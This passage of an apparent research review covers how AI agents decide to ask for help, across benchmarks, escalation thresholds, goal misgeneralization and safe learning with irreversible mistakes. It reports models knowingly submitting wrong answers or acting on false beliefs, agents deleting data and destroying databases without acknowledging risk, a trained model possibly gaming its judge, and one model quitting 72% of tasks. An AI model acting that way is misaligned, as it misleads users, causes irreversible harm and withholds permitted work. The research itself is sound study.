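The pass rates understate how well the models asked, because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. A model with a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, independently of the others, would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds would be 36%, close to Claude's actual 39.3% on database tasks. For GPT-5.4, the same calculation gives less than 1%, far below its actual 17.3%, so it probably resolved most of its blockers in the same few tasks or guessed some of the answers.

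Asking more questions did not reliably resolve more blockers. On coding tasks, Claude asked 4.7 questions per task and GPT-5.4 asked 1.8. Multiplying each count by the model's precision gives about 1.2 useful questions for Claude and 0.9 for GPT-5.4. Claude's 2.9 additional questions per task included only about 0.3 useful ones.

The researchers used another language model to sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause, and found different patterns in the three model families:

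- **The GPT models acted confidently on false beliefs.** In one run, the documentation stated that a certain column did not exist in the database, and GPT-5.4 used the column anyway. Access to the question tool changed little, because these models rarely noticed that anything was missing.
- **Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed a problem and carried on.** On database tasks, the researchers counted 20 runs without the question tool in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In nine of them it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it. With the tool, the count was eight out of 20.
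- **Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures depended on the kind of task.** On database tasks without the question tool, 56% of its failures in using tools came from never running the decisive query. With the question tool this fell to 18%, but most of the remaining failures were queries with the wrong content.

Each of the four models resolved less than 40% of the blockers in coding tasks. The researchers suggest that gaps in the instructions are hard to notice because general programming practice nearly always offers a plausible guess. A database question about "overcrowded" schools more obviously needs a definition of that word.

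### Newer models and finished products

All four models have since been replaced, and the newest models do much better. On December 5, 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the online leaderboard of *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra had 65.3%. The measure isn't labeled, but the figures look like the share of tasks passed in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3% on the leaderboard but 24% in the paper for both kinds of task combined, so the test has probably changed. On the leaderboard, the best score is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6.

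A gap remains even for models that rarely fail at coding itself. In October 2026, Scale Labs, Scale's research arm, listed Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on a newer version of the test that HiL-Bench took its coding tasks from. The model scored 57.0% on HiL-Bench. The tasks and agent software differed, but such a large difference is hard to explain by coding ability.

The software around a model also affects how often it asks for help. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in finished products, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. With default settings, the agents rarely used their built-in question tools. Some products strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code.

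The researchers then added their own question tool and detailed instructions on when and how to ask. Codex's pass rate rose from 7% to 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code's pass rate rose only from 3% to 15%. Codex responded strongly to being told it must ask or fail. Claude Code had usually not asked because it inferred answers from the existing code, and it responded more to a ban on doing so.

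Trinh and colleagues conclude that designers should adjust such instructions for each product. Telling an agent "you will fail if you do not ask" could also produce many needless questions in everyday work, where many requests are complete. The experiment could not reveal this risk because every HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers, so the warning was always true.

### Rewarding questions that hit a blocker

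HiL-Bench also used reinforcement learning to try to improve the judgment of Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. The model received a reward of +0.3 for each question that targeted an unresolved blocker and −0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated an earlier one. At the end of the run, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found.

Suppose a task has four blockers and the model asks five questions, three of which each find a different blocker. The reward is 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45. A model that never asks gets 0. The reward does not depend on whether the model solves the task.

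These reward values favor asking often. With four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and a useless question loses 0.1. Asking raises the expected reward if the chance of finding a new blocker is above 0.1/(0.55 + 0.1), or about 15%. A model that resolved every blocker with 15% precision would have an Ask-F1 of only 27%, so the reward puts more weight on recall than the benchmark's score does. That seems sensible for tasks in which a single missed blocker means failure.

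The researchers trained separate copies of the model on 120 database tasks and 120 coding tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. Precision, recall and the pass rate all rose. Training on one kind of task also improved results on the other, though by less than training on that other kind directly. The researchers see this transfer as their strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill of detecting what it can't work out alone.

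The improvement on both kinds of task may have a simpler explanation. The same simulated person judged the questions in both, so the model may have learned to phrase questions in a way that this judge accepts. Every task was also missing information, so a model that had only learned to ask several specific questions every time would have improved on both too. Testing the trained model with a different judge, and on tasks with no missing information, would help to show whether either explanation is right.

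### Thresholds that differ from model to model

An agent that knows it may be wrong still has to decide whether the risk justifies asking for help. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured the level of risk at which eight language models do so. Each model predicted a yes-or-no outcome from real records, such as whether a lender had approved a loan or a guest had canceled a hotel booking. It then saw its prediction and chose to act on it or to escalate, which meant leaving the decision to a person.

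If a wrong action is R times as bad as escalating and the person is never wrong, then under the break-even rule the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R. For R = 4, that threshold is 75%.

To separate a model's threshold from its confidence, the researchers told each model how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They fitted a straight line to how often each model escalated at different accuracies, and took the accuracy at which the line crossed 50% as the model's implicit threshold.

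| Family | Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 56% |
| | 397B | 81% |
| GPT-5 | nano | 91% |
| | mini | 53% |
| Llama | 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| | 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |
| | Mistral Small 24B | 85% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. None of these thresholds is wrong, because the models had not been told how bad an error or an escalation would be. But GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as an escalation, and GPT-5-nano as if it were 11 times as bad. Swapping one for the other in a working system would therefore change the query policy unintentionally.

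The models' confidence was also unreliable. The researchers removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close on average, at 80% against an actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it was up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

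DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models to the correct threshold for R = 4. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the rule.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, minimal reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Longer reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and longer reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

A model can't work out the 75% threshold unless it is given the costs, so the fairest comparison is between the two rows with stated costs. Between those rows, longer reasoning added 15 points for Qwen and 11 for GPT-5-mini. Stating the costs alone made almost no difference for Qwen, which apparently needed longer reasoning to work out what they implied. The runs with longer reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 for the others.

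Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that included the full calculation: read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by R, and escalate if the result is above 1. With an accuracy of 91% and R = 20, this gives 20 × 0.09 = 1.8, so the model should escalate. The trained model was right in almost every case, including on a movie-recommendation task that was not in its training data.

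When the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. Its decisions were then correct about 84% of the time overall, but only 48% to 68% of the time at R = 4, where the threshold lies close to the invented figures. The training had taught the model to apply the break-even rule to a probability it was given, but had not made it better at estimating that probability.

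### Saying "ask" and then acting

These thresholds come from asking a model what it would do, and models are less cautious when they do the work themselves. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models the same 48 short scenarios in two forms. In the first, the model saw a proposed action, such as deleting a file, and chose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In the second, it received the task and a set of tools, including one for asking the user.

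All ten models asked less often when they had to carry out the task than when they only had to judge whether to ask. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but asked in 4.2% of the runs with tools. The cause is unclear because the two setups differed in several ways. For example, the runs with tools included no mention of permission, and the model had to come up with the action itself.

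When Pochampally put the same decisions to each model in five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which the model chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B. A threshold measured with a single prompt, as in *Act or Escalate?*, may therefore partly reflect the wording of that prompt.

When a written policy determined whether the agent should ask, the three models that Pochampally tested followed it with 97% to 100% accuracy. A designer who knows in advance which actions need a question can list them. Such a list doesn't help with gaps nobody foresaw, which are the kind HiL-Bench tests.

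### How often Claude Code asks

In usage data from real work, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and took this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. But complex tasks usually have more steps, so an agent that asked at random, with the same small probability at each step, would also ask more often on them.

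Many of the agent's stops had little to do with gaps in the request. Besides offering a choice between approaches, the agent stopped to collect diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%) or get approval before acting (11%). Stops to clarify a request are the closest match to HiL-Bench's blockers.

Interruptions by users are just as hard to interpret. People who had used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. But experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action more often, in over 40% of sessions by their 750th, compared with about 20% for people with fewer than 50 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to users watching for problems instead of checking every step in advance. The higher interruption rate may therefore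 reflect a change in how users supervise the agent rather than in how well it asks for help.

Asking a question could not have prevented some interruptions. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The data don't show cases in which the agent should have asked but the user didn't notice. Counting them would require knowing what the user knew and the agent didn't.

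### Questions that could change the plan

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 43 planning problems, such as scheduling staff or routing vehicles, with incomplete records. An operator knows the missing facts but reveals them only when the agent asks about a specific person, vehicle or other item.

Because the tasks are mathematical optimization problems, a computer can calculate what each fact is worth. It finds the plan whose worst shortfall from the best plan, whether the fact is true or false, is smallest, and uses that shortfall as the fact's value. As in Expected Myopic Gain, a fact is worth nothing if the same plan is best in both cases.

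In one task, a candy factory can earn at most $2,800 today. Two ingredients have become more expensive since the records were made. With the old price of glucose syrup, the factory could have earned $3,250, but the best recipe would be the same, so asking about that price is pointless. The new price of maltose changes the best recipe, and an agent that doesn't know that price could fall 9.3% short of the best profit even with the safest recipe.

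Many of the useful facts are paired with a fact that sounds equally important but makes no difference. In a routing task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best routes, and vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which doesn't affect them. An agent that asks about everything learns both kinds of fact equally often, while an agent that asks well learns the useful kind more often.

The three models that asked regularly showed only a weak preference for useful facts over their twins. Before submitting their first plan, they learned 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. This preference disappeared on the larger problems. On most of these, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, more than on any of the textbook-sized problems, but learned only 37% of the useful facts. Over all 43 tasks, 58% of its first plans were impossible to carry out. Its average loss,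 on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.60 when it had to ask and 0.03 when it had every fact from the start, so lack of planning skill was not the main reason for these failures.

The final result can also hide poor questions. If the operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice. GLM-5.3 Flash asked only 0.6 questions per task, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 for the first plan to 0.62 for the last, because it learned from each rejection that something was wrong. Tang and colleagues therefore judge an agent's questions by its first plan.

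Nineteen people also played the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. HiL-Bench's simulated person never reviews the agent's work and always answers a well-aimed question in full, so its scores don't cover this situation. A real user may say only that the result is wrong, and the agent then has to work out what to ask next.

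## Unfamiliar situations and mistakes that cannot be undone

The planning agents could revise a rejected plan, but an agent that has erased the only copy of a database cannot try again, so it must ask for help before it acts. A query policy also has the least data to learn from in these cases, because unfamiliar situations are by definition missing from training, and outside a simulator nobody can collect examples of irreversible mistakes without making them.

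*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents took 97% of their unsafe actions without acknowledging any risk, and that 75% of the unsafe actions were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. Noticing a mistake afterwards made almost no difference to whether agents recovered from it. In software tasks, they recovered 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed the mistake, and in computer-use tasks they recovered 16% to 18% of the time.

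### An agent that learned the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In the usual training levels, the coin is always at the far right, so going to the end of the level earns the same reward as going to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed that when the coin is somewhere else, the trained agent runs past it and heads for the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent is still skilled in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

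Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could fix this. Their agent trained on the usual levels, then played 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. The expert was a second agent that had trained on levels of the new kind. Each query let the expert choose the action for one step. The researchers compared four ways of deciding when to ask:

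- **Confidence:** one of five scores based on the agent's action probabilities or logits falls on the wrong side of a threshold.
- **Unfamiliar image:** the anomaly detector Deep SVDD flags the raw game image.
- **Unfamiliar features:** Deep SVDD flags the agent's internal features.
- **Chance:** the agent asks with a fixed probability at every step.

The agent consistently performed better with help than alone. But at equal query rates, asking at random worked clearly better than using confidence scores to decide when to ask, and about as well as using the two detectors. Danesh and colleagues later found much the same in several environments.

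The confidence scores failed because moving the coin hardly changed them. When the researchers set the threshold at a given percentile of the training scores, the agent asked for help at almost exactly that percentage of steps in the new levels, so it was about as confident overall when pursuing the wrong goal as in training. This makes sense because the scores measure doubt about the next move, and a coin in the middle of the level does not make the end harder to reach. The agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking did better because some of its queries came early enough for the expert to steer the agent to the coin.

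To find out how much better a query policy could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two reference policies on the new levels, with access to the expert. Both did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone. The policy given the raw image asked for help at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal features asked at 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It tended to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

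The researchers conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin, because going right was enough during training and the agent didn't need to track it. The evidence is indirect, since the policy may never have needed to learn about the coin if asking near ledges worked well enough. Training a classifier to locate the coin from the same features would be a more direct test. The raw image does contain the coin, but nothing makes a general anomaly detector give those few pixels more weight than a new background.

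Other researchers have tried to prevent agents from learning the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough to make the agent collect coins anywhere in the level. This is a simple remedy if the designer anticipates the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a training method that aims to limit the agent's worst shortfall across levels. In one of its games, a mouse opens chests with keys. The test levels have at most three reachable chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys has probably learned to value the keys themselves. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether a designer can predict the learned goal from how an agent was trained, using over 100 training pipelines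 and over 250 unfamiliar environments for each. Such predictions could indicate where an agent should ask for help even though it is confident.

### Why trial and error fails

Ordinary learning theory lets an agent make many mistakes as long as they become rarer. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million is doing well by this standard, because its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of being fatal, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving the shorter run and a 0.004% chance of surviving the longer one.

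*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). The agent has no information about which is which, and it can't find out by trying because its first choice is permanent. Avoiding untried actions doesn't work either, because one of them leads to Heaven. Many theoretical guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable or that the agent is regularly reset. Others compare the agent's performance only with the best that was still possible after its errors, so an agent stuck in Hell counts as a success.

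An expert lets the agent learn about an action without trying it. In this model the agent learns only from the expert's answers and never sees a reward. Plaut and colleagues chose this design because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was.

The agent also has to apply old answers to new states, since it may never meet exactly the same state twice. The researchers call the necessary assumption local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s. If the expert would choose action a in state s and chose a′ in an earlier state s′, then

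|μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)| ≤ K × distance(s, s′),

where K is a constant. Reusing an answer from a state 0.02 away therefore adds at most 0.02K to the risk.

This assumption is not enough by itself. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if it runs long enough, even if the expert never would. The proof divides a line into many short sections and picks the safe action in each one independently, so the agent can't use an answer in one section to infer the safe action in the next.

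Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 queries, with K = 1. The agent never gets an answer for at least 9,000 sections, so it can only guess in those. Each wrong guess adds an average of 0.0025 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, but the agent makes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive results therefore also assume that the expert follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as "stop above a certain steepness". For many such classes, they also require that the states not be too concentrated in any small region.

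### What the guarantee promises

The 2025 guarantee covers an agent that is never reset, in a world with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes. Let T be the number of steps and n the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The loss is the expert's expected total reward minus the agent's, when each starts from the same state and then goes its own way. For a fixed problem, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss and the expected number of queries both grow no faster than

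T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

This grows more slowly than T, so the loss per step and the query rate both shrink towards zero, at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+2)). The agent's average reward therefore approaches or exceeds the expert's.

The algorithm works as follows at each step.

1. A learner keeps a weight for each rule the expert might be following, and uses the weights to propose an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest stored state in which the expert chose that same action.
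3. If this state is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks, follows the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise, the agent carries out the proposal.
5. At randomly chosen steps, the agent asks even if the state is familiar, and lowers the weights of the rules that disagree with the expert.

The random queries in step 5 serve the same purpose as the checks in apple tasting.

### An example on a line

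Suppose a robot's state is the steepness of a slope, from 0 to 1. The expert drives on slopes up to 0.60 and stops on steeper ones. The robot has stored three answers: "drive" at 0.20 and 0.55, and "stop" at 0.80. With ε = 0.10 and no random queries, the next five states might go like this:

| Steepness | Proposal | Nearest matching answer | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | drive | 0.20 | 0.05 | drives without asking |
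| 0.40 | drive | 0.55 | 0.15 | asks, and the expert answers "drive" |
| 0.45 | drive | 0.40 | 0.05 | drives without asking |
| 0.72 | drive | 0.55 | 0.17 | asks, and the expert answers "stop" |
| 0.62 | drive | 0.55 | 0.07 | drives, but the expert would have stopped |

At 0.72, the robot is only 0.08 from a stored answer, but that answer was "stop", so it doesn't show that driving is safe. At 0.62, the robot makes a mistake without asking. Local generalization limits the added risk to 0.07K, or 3.5 percentage points if K is 0.5.

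The distance rule limits the harm from each mistake, and the learner limits the number of mistakes. In one dimension, the algorithm sets ε to 1/√T and makes about T^(3/4) random queries. The table gives rough sizes, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Steps T | ε | Random queries | Mistakes | Added risk over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 (10%) | 10 | 10 × 0.01K = 0.1K |
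| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 (1%) | 100 | 100 × 0.0001K = 0.01K |

The longer run has the lower total risk because the algorithm sets ε based on T, so it uses a stricter definition of "familiar" from the start. One catastrophe can eliminate the reward from every remaining step, so the bound on the loss is the added risk multiplied by T, or 1,000K for 10,000 steps.

The query rate falls much more slowly when there are more dimensions. To reduce it by a factor of ten, a run must be 10,000 times longer with one dimension and 10²² times longer with ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly for this reason and partly because it needs too much computation. They expect that starting with recorded expert answers could substantially reduce the number of queries.

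### Measuring what matters

The agent doesn't need to know K, but it must measure distances correctly. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly above 3 mm, the agent would have to treat a 3.1 mm spot as very different from a 3 mm one, although they are almost the same size.

In CoinRun, if the agent's features omit the coin, two states that differ only in the coin's position have a distance of zero, and no choice of ε will make the agent ask. In the raw image, the distance is more than zero, but it may be smaller than the distance produced by a harmless change of background.

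Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is a general problem. An input can be ambiguous without being unfamiliar, and its features can be far from the training data for reasons other than unfamiliarity. They found that larger models, more data and better estimates of uncertainty don't remove this mismatch. The guarantee therefore depends on a detector that nobody yet knows how to build for complex inputs.

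### When the expert is wrong, busy or absent

The guarantee is relative to the expert, so it means little if the expert is unsafe. An expert with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per step gets through 1,000 steps without one only 37% of the time, and an agent that matches the expert does no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no expert is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

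The theory also assumes that the situation will not change while the agent waits for an answer. That assumption failed during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation first. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. The local transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 of the cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

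An event that makes one agent ask for help often makes all of them ask at the same time. Suppose 1,500 cars each ask once every five hours and each answer takes 30 seconds. That is 300 requests an hour, enough to occupy 2.5 operators. If a power cut makes each car ask every ten minutes, 75 operators are needed. Waymo responded to this problem by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can proceed more decisively. This shortens the queue, but it also means fewer human checks in unusual conditions.

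An agent with no expert to ask can sometimes stop instead. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions, such as making payments or controlling door locks. Telling the models that they must quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information raised safety scores by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely allowing the models to quit raised safety by 0.17. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score improved most, from 1.0 to 2.2, but it quit 72% of the tasks.

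The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because it includes open-weight models that rarely quit. Among the six proprietary models, the loss was about 0.10. The tasks were designed to be risky and incomplete, so the results don't show how often the models would abandon an ordinary request. Quitting is safe only where doing nothing is safe, and it was not safe for the cars that stopped in traffic.

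### Asking as a result of cautious planning

In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) studied an agent that sees a handwritten digit and chooses among 11 actions, with no distance threshold or rule about when to ask. Naming the digit correctly earns 1, naming it wrongly earns 0, and the eleventh action always earns 0.25. The researchers describe the eleventh action as asking for help, but the agent isn't told this and receives no answer.

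The agent trains many neural networks to predict the reward of each action. Their predictions match on digits but can differ on anything else. The planning method, k-of-N, repeatedly draws N of these networks and improves the current policy against the k that predict the lowest reward for it. Suppose three networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for calling a picture of a boot a "7". The average is 0.33, which is higher than the 0.25 for asking for help, so an ordinary agent answers "7". An agent that plans for the worst of the three expects 0 from "7" and asks for help.

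The most cautious version planned for the worst of 20 networks. It still classified at least 96% of new digits correctly and asked for help with at most 2% of them. When it planned for one unfamiliar image at a time, it asked for help with 89% of clothing images and 68% of letters, compared with about 2% and 1% for an agent that relied on a single network. The letters it answered without help, such as "o" and "s", resemble digits.

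When it instead planned for a whole set of images at once, the figures fell to 29% and 6%. This is likely because a network that predicts low rewards for one image may predict high ones for another, so the worst case over the whole set is milder.

In another task, help was only sometimes available, and a signal in the input showed when. An agent that answered with the digit d earned d + 1 if it was right and lost (d + 2)/9 if it was wrong. A blind guess therefore lost 0.1 on average whichever digit the agent chose, but the stakes rose from +1 or −0.22 for a "0" to +10 or −1.22 for a "9". Asking for help earned 0.05 when it was available and lost 1.22 when it was not.

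When shown clothing, the cautious agents asked for help much more often than the other agents did if help was available. If help was unavailable, they never asked and instead named lower digits, which limited the possible loss. They had learned both responses from the rewards for ordinary digits.

This caution depends on the agent having enough experience to know that help is reliable. When the researchers added noise to the rewards, planning for the worst case made the agent ask for help with 10% of the training images, but not with only 1%.

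Mohammedalamen and colleagues also tested a simulated car that had encountered obstacles only in roadside ditches. When obstacles appeared on the road, an ordinary agent almost always drove at full speed. The cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of their networks predicted that a collision on the road would be as bad as one in a ditch.

The same approach could in principle help in CoinRun, where "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training rewards equally well. If some networks learned one goal and some the other, their predictions would differ once the coin moved. But if they all learned "reach the end", the agent would again have no reason to ask for help.

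The method also assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions change the world and is unsure only about the rewards. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) addresses the opposite case, in which the goal is known but the same actions can have different outcomes. Its planner, CoLaP, learns from recordings without rewards or an expert. It predicts several possible futures for each plan and scores them by the expected time to reach the goal, so a robot that falls through the ice counts as far from its goal even if it is right beside it. CoLaP had the highest average success rate on nine simulated tasks with irreversible outcomes, but such a planner can learn little about dangers that its recordings don't contain.
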